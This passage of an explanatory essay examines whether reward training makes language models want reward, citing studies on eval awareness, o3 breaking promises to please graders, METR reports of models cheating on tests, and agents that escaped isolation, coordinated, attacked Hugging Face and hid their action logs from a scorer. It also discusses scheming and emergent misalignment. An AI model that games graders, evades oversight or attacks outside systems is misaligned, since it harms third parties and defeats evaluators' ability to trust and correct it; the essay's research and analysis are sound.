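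They used these directions to build a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. When its next token would differ from the trained model's, the program uses the trained model's internal activity to identify which type of step is due, and nudges the base model in the matching direction. For models trained with rewards, the hybrid recovered about 76 per cent of the improvement while nudging 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. For models trained on examples, it recovered about 11 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while examples can teach it new ones.

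The hybrid needs the trained model to run beside it and signal each change of step, so reward training added this timing as well as the 24 per cent that the hybrid failed to recover. Knowing when to abandon an approach is a large part of being good at mathematics. It is also the part that matters most for motivation, because a tendency depends largely on when a system uses its abilities. For example, two people may lie equally well but on different occasions, one only for profit and the other only to spare people's feelings.

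Neuroscientists propose roughly this division of labour between the cortex and striatum, with dopamine helping to train the choice among actions that the cortex makes available. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, reinforcement fine-tuning and dopamine learning are more alike in what they change than one would guess, given that fine-tuning acts on a single network.

### Evidence that reward creates

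The evidence that reward training can create new abilities comes largely from longer or differently designed training. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions for about 2,000 steps, over four times as long as the run in the table above. The trained model did better than the starting model however many attempts each was given, and it solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model always failed.

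ProRL used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. With these resets, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each stage but not over the whole of training. Under the formula with β at 0.2, an answer that starts at 0.1 per cent ideally reaches 13 per cent in one stage. A second stage starting from 13 per cent takes it to 96 per cent, the same result as halving β.

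ProRL, however, started from a model that had already learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek's much larger R1, rather than from a plain base model. A record of complete failure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that succeeds once in 100 tries on average would fail 256 times in a row about 8 per cent of the time.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues used an artificial task to avoid this uncertainty. They invented functions that change strings of letters and taught a model what each one did. They then rewarded it for working out the result of applying one function after another. The model learned to do this with combinations it had never seen and with longer chains than any it had practised. Training on examples of the single functions did not produce this ability, so reward training had built a new skill from ones the model already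 had.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* suggests that some of the earlier failures came from the algorithm. Using formal proofs, which a computer can check exactly, it found that GRPO tends to strengthen correct answers that were already probable and to neglect rare ones. With extra credit for rare correct proofs, the trained model solved more problems across a wide range of attempt limits. Another possible remedy is a curriculum, which orders problems so that success on some prepares the model for others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take a model beyond its base version.

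Whether an ability counts as new depends partly on whether we look at single steps or the whole task. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If reward training raises its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it will complete the proof about 12 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step, but before training it almost never finished the proof. Human skills often grow this way too, and so does birdsong. A young zebra finch can already make sounds, and reward helps it turn its babbling into a song it could not produce before.

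The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Short reward training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes existing successes more frequent, and longer training can combine small skills into larger ones. The equivalent for motives would be a model that learned from text to plan, keep a secret and care about a score, and then learned through reward to do all three together. None of these experiments tested for that, because they measured correct answers and not what the model was pursuing.

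### How much computing power goes into rewards?

The share of computing power that developers use for reward training has grown quickly. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million processor-hours to train its V3 model and about 147,000 to turn it into R1, an addition of around 5 per cent. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart showing that reward training used roughly as much computing power as pretraining. The coding software company Cursor said in February 2026 that post-training its Composer 1.5 model had taken more computing power than pretraining the base model. Leading developers rarely publish the split for their largest models, so it is clear from these figures only that the share now varies widely.

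Byrnes accepts that the computing power used for reward training has grown but argues that it is a poor measure of influence. Most of it is used to generate answers, not to change parameters. In pretraining, a model gets 10,000 corrections from a 10,000-token document, one for each token, whereas in reward training a 10,000-token solution to a maths problem may get a single mark, right or wrong. By his reasoning, reward training would still affect the parameters much less than pretraining if both used the same computing power.

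A correct solution receives only a single mark, but the update makes all 10,000 of its tokens more probable. Unlike a pretraining document, the mark can't supply a better token than the ones the model tried. Because each mark carries little information, there is a limit to how quickly reward can teach something unfamiliar, but it can still strengthen the model's existing habits very effectively.

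It is unclear how well Byrnes's evidence applies to the most advanced models. The three papers he cites used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the longest training run that Yue and colleagues did themselves had 450 steps. Byrnes told Shapira that he was unsure how far to trust papers by researchers outside the large companies, because those researchers may not know the best methods. He also wrote in 2025 that his rule of thumb might fail if training with verifiable rewards grew enough, and that people should then worry more about models that deceive.

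### Choosing one character

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out a version of the selection view in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In its version, a model learns to write many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects one of them, the helpful assistant, makes it appear by default and refines it. On this account, a user who talks to the chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

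The selection resembles inferring from a series of clues who is speaking. Suppose developers reward a kind of answer that the careful mathematician gives 80 per cent of the time and the bluffer gives 20 per cent of the time. Each rewarded answer multiplies the odds in favour of the mathematician by four. If her probability starts at 1 in 1,000, ten such answers raise it to about 999 in 1,000. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows how a little post-training could determine the character of a model pretrained on trillions of tokens.

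On this view, a rewarded answer also carries information about the kind of person who would have written it, which could affect behaviour far from the training task. Anthropic uses this idea to explain why training a model to cheat on coding tasks can make it misbehave elsewhere. It also cites evidence that some of the internal patterns its models use to represent a trait in fictional or real people are active when the assistant displays that trait.

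If the persona view is right, a finished model's motives should be mostly human, since people wrote the characters. Asking what sort of person gives the answers that developers reward would then be a better guide to those motives than arguments about how dopamine attaches desire to a new object. Reward training could still select an unpleasant character, because pretraining text also contains swindlers, fanatics and the scheming computers of science fiction.

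Anthropic leaves open whether the assistant character accounts for all of the model's behaviour. There could be other goals behind the character, as in Yudkowsky's picture of an actress with a mask, or the underlying network could have no goals at all and simply run the character. The persona view is strongest when training asks for a recognisable kind of reply, such as a polite email, because people who write that way are easy to find in pretraining text. A system that learns over millions of attempts to run software tools for hours at a time may move away from anything a human character would do.

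### Does more reward make a model more ruthless?

Byrnes thinks it does. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he asks how any system could found a successful company or invent a new science, since random actions would almost never do this. He sees only two explanations that work in practice. Either the system has learned from people what they do in similar situations, or it has a goal and searches for actions that achieve it.

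Byrnes thinks a system that searches for results is ruthless by default. It looks for whatever works, including options its designers would have ruled out had they thought of them. He calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn a mild goal into an extreme one. For example, a reward for making someone happy favours drugging that person if that works, and a punishment for lying becomes a punishment for getting caught. He says people who worked with such systems before language models became dominant saw this constantly.

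Imitation avoids the problem because the people who wrote the text were mostly not ruthless. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes divides a base model's behaviour into three parts: kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as rudeness and incoherence. Suppose these make up 50, 1 and 49 per cent of the behaviour. Training on human ratings removes the rude and incoherent answers. Raters see the same polite reply from both kinds of kindness, so both grow by the same factor and their ratio stays at 50 to 1. After training, about 98 per cent of the behaviour is lasting kindness. In the KL formula, too, answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio.

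In his view, verifiable-reward training changes the ratio because it rewards success by any means the checking program accepts. If cheating sometimes earns a higher score, the tendencies behind cheating grow faster. He points to reports from frequent users that the reasoning models of 2025 lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Better tests would reduce the damage. He describes a trade-off in which developers gain competence but lose some trustworthiness, and he doesn't know whether that loss can fall to zero.

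Byrnes worries more about systems that keep learning for years. He imagines millions of AIs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with the task of inventing new sciences as humanity did. They would have no human text to imitate in sciences that did not yet exist, so they would need another way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they chose by results, each update would dilute their original kindness. If they had no reliable way to choose, errors would build up and the system would become less capable. Byrnes doubts that language models could do this at all, but if they could, he expects the process to make them ruthless.

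One commenter on the post objected that developers could keep training a model's character while it learned new things, so that it never lost its kindness entirely. A person's existing values also shape what they learn from experience. For example, someone who notices that meeting a sales target means cheating a friend may conclude that the target was wrong. Byrnes replied that such learning still needs some standard for telling good ideas from bad, and that enough training against any standard would gradually remove whatever the standard failed to measure.

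Other commenters doubted that imitation and the pursuit of results are the only options. For example, people learn a great deal from things that merely surprise them, which is neither. But on Byrnes's account of the brain, this predictive learning supplies knowledge, and something else has to turn the knowledge into action. There is a stronger objection to his claim that every search for results is ruthless. One commenter pointed out that a planner compares predictions using its own learned concepts, which could include loyalty or keeping promises. Byrnes agrees that such a system is possible, because the human brain is one, and he is trying to work out how to write a reward that has the same effect as the brain's social drives.

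A further objection was that pretending to be kind is hard work. Someone who only pretended to be a friend would eventually slip up, and developers can watch an AI much more closely than people watch each other. Byrnes thinks most people find deception tiring for emotional reasons, since keeping two stories apart is easy. People do it when they talk about a television character and then about the actor. He also argues that training a model against a detector for bad intentions would teach it to hide them.

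The argument is strongest for systems that learn mainly from reward, and no measurement shows how close current language models are to that point. It also assumes that the reward captures only part of what people want. If raters or programs could reward honesty as reliably as correct arithmetic, more reward training would not have to make models less honest. Programs can check arithmetic exactly but not honesty, which is a good reason to worry about a growing share of training with verifiable rewards in particular.

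When a commenter asked what would change his mind, Byrnes named three results that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model from random parameters with verifiable rewards, and got something that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model still behaved decently after so much reward training that its reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might be confused if reward training produced answers that the base model would give less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, even with the cleverest sampling. DeepSeek's R1-Zero doesn't test the first case because it was pretrained.

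## Does reinforcement make a model want reward?

Byrnes expects reward training to favour whatever earns a high score. But a model can earn high scores without wanting them, just as people who enjoy dinner with friends seldom go for the dopamine. Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, argued in 2022 that training with rewards does not generally make a system aim for reward. He based much of his argument on what people are like.

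### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. A person going out for pizza would fit this definition if they would rather have the brain's reward signal without the pizza than the pizza without the signal.

Suppose you go for pizza with friends after work, and the first bite triggers reward in your brain. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led you there, perhaps that it would be fun to see your friends or that the pizza shop was nearby. These thoughts aren't about reward, so the update makes you like friends and pizza shops more. If you had been thinking about how the pizza would trigger your reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too. With enough repetition, you could start eating in order to trigger reward.

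Turner then considers a robot trained by someone who presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot works out that the button causes the updates. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that spends its time pressing the button clears no rubbish. Turner thinks people usually avoid stimulating their own reward systems for the same reason.

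The argument doesn't apply to a learner that stumbles on the button too early. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a lever that sent a small current into their brains, and some of the rats pressed it hundreds of times an hour. A rat needs no concept of reward to do this, because a single accidental press is enough to reinforce pressing. Turner therefore advises developers to keep the button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing would do to it.

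Turner also answers two theoretical arguments that reinforcement makes a model want reward. The first is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably learn the policy that collects the most reward. But the proofs assume that the learner explores thoroughly, which for a person would mean trying every drug and every way of dying. The second is that training selects models with high rewards, so it must select models that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for spreading their genes without producing animals that want to do so. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours an agent that heads for red things as much as one that heads for reward.

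Turner limited his claim to policy gradient algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE. Developers train language models with algorithms from this family, so his argument applies directly to those models.

### What critics make of the human example

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human ratings, thinks people are weak evidence about whether reinforcement makes a model want reward. The brain does much more than search for behaviour that earns reward, and he thinks its other processes strongly affect what people pursue. He doubts, for example, that reinforcement explains why parents want their children to succeed or why people fear death. If some human wants have another source, we can learn little about what reinforcement would do on its own from the fact that people don't live for reward.

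Christiano bases his own expectation on a comparison of two rules that a capable system might follow, "do what I expect to be rewarded" and "complete the task". They produce the same behaviour only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Suppose one coding problem in 50 has a faulty test that rejects correct programs. A model that tries only to solve the problems can score at most 98 per cent, while one that tries to satisfy the tests can score 100, so training would slightly but steadily favour the second model.

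A reply in the same discussion was that the order of events matters. Early in training, reward and task usually go together, so a learner might come to want the task, the reward or both. If it mainly wants the task by the time it understands its situation, it may try to preserve that preference, and how it would do so depends on when the updates happen. For example, someone who wants people to eat raspberries should avoid addictive drugs, which could end that wish. But if the wish were genetic, the person would preserve it by having many descendants.

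Reinforcement fine-tuning is closer to the genetic case, because the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring answers. A model that wants something unrelated to reward could protect that want by scoring well. The desire to protect existing wants, which keeps a person away from a powerful reward, could therefore lead a model to pursue one.

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who studied dopamine, goes further and argues that people do pursue reward, but badly. He says that people make important decisions by imagining the results of each option and choosing the one they predict will turn out best. An agent that decides this way pursues reward, and does so more effectively as its predictions improve. Herd applies this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any pleasant experience they liked. People usually say they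 would refuse to enter it, which seems to support Turner. Herd explains the refusal by arguing that people judge a plan from a few vivid outcomes, so the easily pictured distress of the family they would leave behind outweighs years of pleasure.

Turner concedes some of this in a footnote, where he guesses that most people would choose pleasure without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure.

Herd's argument is strong for a system that uses reward forecasts to make choices. Standard reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't build such a system, because neither GRPO's baseline nor PPO's value model helps choose the words. A language model's written reasoning can still include guesses about which answer a grader would like best, but this will become a habit only if training strengthens it. Herd accepts that Turner's claim may fit today's language models, though he expects developers to turn them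 into agents with explicit goals.

### Thoughts about reward that come before reward

Turner's argument therefore depends on whether a learner already thinks about reward when reinforcement starts. In 2022 he considered why a beginner wouldn't think "if I put the rubbish away, I will get a reward", and answered that it might as well think "if I put the rubbish away, the wall will be blue". This is reasonable for an infant, or a robot that learns from scratch, because neither has any idea of reward when it receives its first one.

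A pretrained language model has already learned about grading from the text it was trained to predict, so when a prompt looks like a test question, a thought about how the answer will be graded is a natural continuation. In 2025, Turner added a note to his essay saying that he had not understood in 2022 that pretraining would allow such thoughts early in reward training. He now thinks that training on human ratings may well strengthen them, and that experiments have to settle the question.

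A rare thought could become common if it helps a model earn reward. Suppose a model considers how it will be marked in 1 per cent of its answers, and those answers succeed 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the rest. In the simplified arithmetic used earlier for choosing a character, each rewarded answer multiplies the odds of the thought by 60/50, or 1.2. After about 25 rewarded answers, the model would consider the marking about half the time. The share would stay at 1 per cent if the thought didn't help, and at zero if the model never had it. Real training is far less tidy, but a habit of thinking about the score can grow this way only if the thought sometimes occurs and makes success more likely.

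The robot with the button also had a reason to refuse, because it already cared about rubbish when it learned about the button. People, too, have wanted particular things for years before they hear of dopamine. But a base model's motives change with the document it is continuing, so it may have no stable desire to protect when reward training begins.

### Do models think about how they are scored?

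Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs that the model is aware of the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports such signs at a rate of 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, so the comparison can't show that reward training caused the difference. Hobbhahn also reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they induced it.

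Following one model through its training is more informative. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. The version published by OpenAI reports that metagaming increased while OpenAI's o3 and newer models were being rewarded for improving their abilities. The increase appeared in tests of ability, tests of whether models behave as intended, and games. According to the discussion under *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the rise in o3 came before any safety training.

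*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* gives a sceptical reading of the published transcripts. One comes from a set of questions about a model's own circumstances, where some thought about testing is hardly surprising. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves say that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same stretch of training, and that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

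Written reasoning is also an incomplete record. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested two versions of o3 from its training run. The models discussed the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39 to 42 per cent, so in some transcripts they aimed at the grader without discussing it.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader would change its behavior. A model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or suspect a test, so they instead trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only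 by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The team ran the experiment on an early and a late version of o3, neither of which had safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in reward training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

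The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Reading that the grader rewards honesty had a much larger effect and made the model honest.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether longer training had simply made o3 more responsive to anything it read. They used 14 coding evaluations and trivial style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. During training, the model became more sensitive to the grader's preferences. Its sensitivity changed much less when the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved. The increase varied between evaluations, and the versions tested were not the one that OpenAI released.

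Psychologists use a similar test on rats. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. The rats pressed the lever less, even though no pellets came during the test, so the pressing depended on how much they wanted the pellets. Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing out of habit.

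More training made rats less sensitive to the outcome but made o3 more sensitive to the grader. One likely reason is that the rats practised a single action for a single reward, while a model is trained on many different tasks, and working out what the grader rewards is useful in nearly all of them.

Cheating is a more visible sign of interest in the score, but it is weaker evidence of motive. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same software. The model sometimes extracted hidden information about the tests instead of solving the problem, and METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment.

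The cheating undermined METR's main measurement, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted it as success. METR cautions that prompt wording can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to approve the report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

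The US standards agency NIST counts a solution as cheating in an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood this. METR's definition is also based on behaviour, such as exploiting a bug in the test environment. A model that cheats under either definition might want the score, might be following a habit from training, or might have misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

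### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had asked them to do either. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning, and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

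Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks. Within hours the group worked out how to produce the proof for any task without doing the work. But the agents believed, from reading a paper about the test, that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the proof. They searched for ways to fool this scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's setup had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the proof they already had.

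METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive: 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR had no time to check these labels closely, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern.

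The pattern is hard to explain unless something in the agents was directed at the score. An agent that wanted only the hidden data would have stopped after getting it, and one that wanted to do the task as intended would have reported that the task was impossible. A fixed habit is also unlikely to explain several days of improvised research into a scorer that did not exist, although habits from training may have contributed.

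The agents' lack of interest in disguising their written reasoning does look like a habit. They tried to disguise the record of their actions, but a scorer with the full record could also have read their reasoning. METR is unsure why they treated the two differently. It suggests that the model may have learned during training not to worry about scorers reading its reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning.

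Other behaviour doesn't fit a simple wish for a high score. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, so that others could learn from the result. Many of them thought they had little to lose, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and METR saw no sign of them leaving the work to others. This could be comradeship learned from human writing, or a wish for reward that extends to other copies of the same model. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so its findings don't show which explanation is right.

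### Habit, score or reward?

A model could behave as if it cares about its score for several reasons. It might have a habit that happens to score well, or it might want a high score on the current task. It might want reward itself, meaning the signal that changes its parameters. Or it might want something else and treat high scores as a means to it.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why training does not easily select one of these motives over another. They treat training as a selection process, in which a pattern inside the network gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. In a coding agent, for example, a pattern that leads to good answers gains influence over the finished model because those answers pass tests and earn reward. That influence could then serve a further purpose, such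 as their example of filling the world with paperclips. A competent model that aims for reward earns the maximum, and so does one that aims to make paperclips and must be deployed to do so, which they call a schemer. A "kludge" of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, can also earn the maximum.

Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons for expecting each of these. A general motive such as seeking reward works even in new tasks where the model has no habits yet, so varied training should favour it. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a handful of narrow motives may be enough. Scheming has the advantage that a very wide range of long-term goals would make a model want to be deployed. They also point out that training stops well before a model is perfect. Many models probably never try certain cheats that would have earned reward, which is close to Turner's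 point about untried drugs.

The possibilities do differ in what a model should do when its circumstances change:

| What training has produced | It learns that graders now prefer something else | It learns that the score will not affect training | Developers offer a high reward for behaviour they would then train away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A habit that scores well | Carries on as before | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |
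| A wish for a high score on the task | Changes its behaviour | Still pursues the score | Accepts |
| A wish for reward as such | Changes its behaviour | May lose interest in the score | Accepts |
| Another aim that high scores serve | Changes while it thinks scores matter | Loses interest in the score | Declines, to avoid being changed |

The experiment with the broken promises tests the first kind of change, and the late version of o3 did not behave as if it were acting out of habit. The result also casts doubt on another explanation that Mallen and Shlegeris raise, that a model may still wish to please its developers after training but have false beliefs about what they want. The documents stated that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the late version still sided with the grader. But the result fits the other three rows of the table equally well. Højmark and colleagues say that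 their definition doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else.

The Hugging Face incident comes closer to the second kind of change, because it happened in an evaluation, and evaluation scores don't ordinarily alter a model's parameters. If the agents knew that, they were pursuing the score rather than reward in the strict sense. We don't know what most of them believed. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect a model that wants reward to chase the score anyway, in case it is being trained.

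Developers could try the third kind of change, openly offering the model reward for bad behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris call this an "honest test". It works only if the model believes the offer. In Højmark and colleagues' examples, one model said it should choose the user's preference because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, interpreted a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

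Whether a model wants reward might also change as it reflects on its motives, just as a person's wants can. Someone who learns how dopamine works may decide that dopamine doesn't matter to them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) names reflection as the most important thing the selection account leaves out.

Training beliefs into a model, as Højmark and colleagues did, might avoid the problem of the model not believing its prompt. Researchers could train one copy on documents saying that evaluation scores feed back into training, and another copy on documents saying that they don't. If both copies pursued the score equally hard, the model would seem to want the score itself, or to be following a habit. If only the first copy did, it would be pursuing reward, or something it expected reward to help it get.

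## Does the motive behind a rewarded act affect what is learned?

A model can write the same correct answer out of habit, to get a high score or to serve a hidden aim, and earn the same reward each time. Neuroscience and several experiments on language models since 2025 suggest that the motive still affects what is learned, which would not happen if reward strengthened only the answer.

Dopamine in the striatum changes the connections from the cortex that have been active in the last second or two. The cortical neurons active at that moment represent what the animal perceives and what it is trying to get, as well as its movement, and the dopamine reaches all of their connections. Suppose a teacher praises two pupils for the same page of correct fractions. The girl did the page because she enjoys fractions, and the boy did it because he wanted the praise. If this argument is right, the praise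 makes her keener on fractions and him keener on pleasing teachers, because different thoughts were active in each of them.

The finding about recently active connections comes from mouse brain slices, so extending it to motives is an inference, though a natural one if motives are patterns of activity in the cortex.

### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

A motive can also affect whether an act is rewarded at all. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the learner's visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from the behaviorist psychologists, who refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. He says almost every reward function in AI research is behaviorist, including those in reinforcement fine-tuning, where the score depends only on the text of the answer.

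Byrnes thinks the human rewards behind friendship and morality work differently. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he describes someone who hears a confusing remark from an important person and realises an hour later that it was a compliment. The pleasure comes with the realisation, although nothing visible has happened. He explains pride similarly. People imagine how they look to friends and idols, perhaps 10,000 times a day by his guess, and each time they get a faint version of the reward that real approval would bring. A person who keeps a lost wallet when nobody is watching can therefore still feel ashamed.

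Songbirds may offer a simple example in animals. Their brains suppress the dopamine error signal when they sing to a mate, even though the song can sound nearly the same as in practice, so the signal depends on what the song is for.

Byrnes argues that a reward for visible behaviour can't teach a learner to dislike breaking rules. He imagines a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts. Then the guards die in a riot, the front door is open and a bus is waiting outside. Nobody would expect the man to stay in his cell because punishment had taught him to dislike escaping. He has separate concepts for escaping successfully and for trying to escape and getting caught, and the punishments only taught him to tell them apart. Byrnes doesn't expect a learner to settle on the simpler rule of never breaking out, since game-playing programs already learn that touching a ghost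 in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue.

However, the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, while a language model that has mostly learned to write as law-abiding people do may not start with a wish that punishment has to overcome. According to Byrnes, the argument would apply to language models only if their competence someday came overwhelmingly from reward training.

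In reinforcement fine-tuning, a reward that ignores motives can still change them, because the update depends on more than the reward. If a checking program gives 1 to both an honest solution and a successful cheat, the gradient for each still depends on how the network arrived at it.

### What payment does to interest

The best-known human evidence comes from rewarding people for doing what they already enjoy. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett chose 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised one group a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing, gave a second group the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and gave a third group nothing. A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out during free play and observers recorded who used them. The children who had been promised a certificate spent 8.6 per cent of their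 time drawing, against 18.1 per cent for the surprised group and 16.7 per cent for the group without one.

The surprised children had also drawn and received the same certificate, but they couldn't have drawn to get it. Psychologists call the loss of interest the undermining effect. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that promised rewards for completing a task reduced later free-time interest by about a third of a standard deviation, while praise increased it by about as much. Judy Cameron and other critics have long argued that the effect is narrow, and in 2001 they found that rewards can increase interest in tasks people consider dull.

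Kou Murayama and colleagues looked for the effect in the brain in 2010. They asked 28 people to stop a stopwatch within a twentieth of a second of the five-second mark, a game most people find mildly addictive. In the first session, in a brain scanner, half of the players earned 200 yen, about two dollars, for each success. The other half were paid an amount that didn't depend on how well they played. Everyone then spent three minutes alone in a room with the game and some things to read, and those who had been paid for successes played less. In a second session, nobody earned anything for successes.

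In the first session, the front part of the striatum responded more strongly to success than to failure, and the difference was larger in the paid group. In the second session, the difference had essentially vanished in the paid group but not in the other group. A theory in which reward simply adds to the value of an act would not predict this, because the paid players had received more reward for the same button presses.

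We can't tell from the experiment which connections changed. The scanner measured blood flow, which is only indirectly related to dopamine, and each group had just 14 people. Reward prediction error may also offer a simpler explanation. If players had come to expect both 200 yen and the pleasure of winning, the pleasure alone may have produced little or no positive error, and the striatum's response would then have reflected the missing payment.

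Motive-dependent learning explains why payment might fail to build interest, since a child who works for praise learns about praise. It doesn't so easily explain why interest would fall below its starting point. Lepper and his colleagues proposed that the children inferred their own motives by looking back on their drawing. A prize was enough to explain why they drew, so the drawing was weaker evidence that they liked to draw. Something very similar seems to happen in language models, which learn from text that contains many judgements about why people do things.

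### Insecure code, with and without a good reason

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the results of training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. The users in these examples had not asked for the flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what developers and users want.

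A control experiment used the same insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as a computer security class. Models trained on this version, like models trained on secure code, showed almost no misbehaviour on the same questions. The assistant's answers were identical in the two insecure sets, so the difference in behaviour came from the reason for writing the code.

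Betley and colleagues trained on example answers, without rewards. But an example answer changes the model much as a rewarded answer would, so it should reinforce the same kinds of thing.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The misbehaviour appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping training early often avoided it. The effect also depends heavily on the data and model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

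The difference between the educational control and the plain insecure version is also less clear than it first appeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study of open models in which the educational version caused less misbehaviour than the insecure version, but still significantly more than no training. In the paper's own experiments, misbehaviour rates did not consistently differ between the two versions. The innocent reason seems to reduce the effect by an amount that varies from model to model.

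### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a test of whether real reward training could have the same effect. They trained a model on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training, choosing ones in which they knew it could cheat. To make sure it found the cheats, they first described them in the prompt or in extra training documents. One cheat was to make the program exit before any test could fail.

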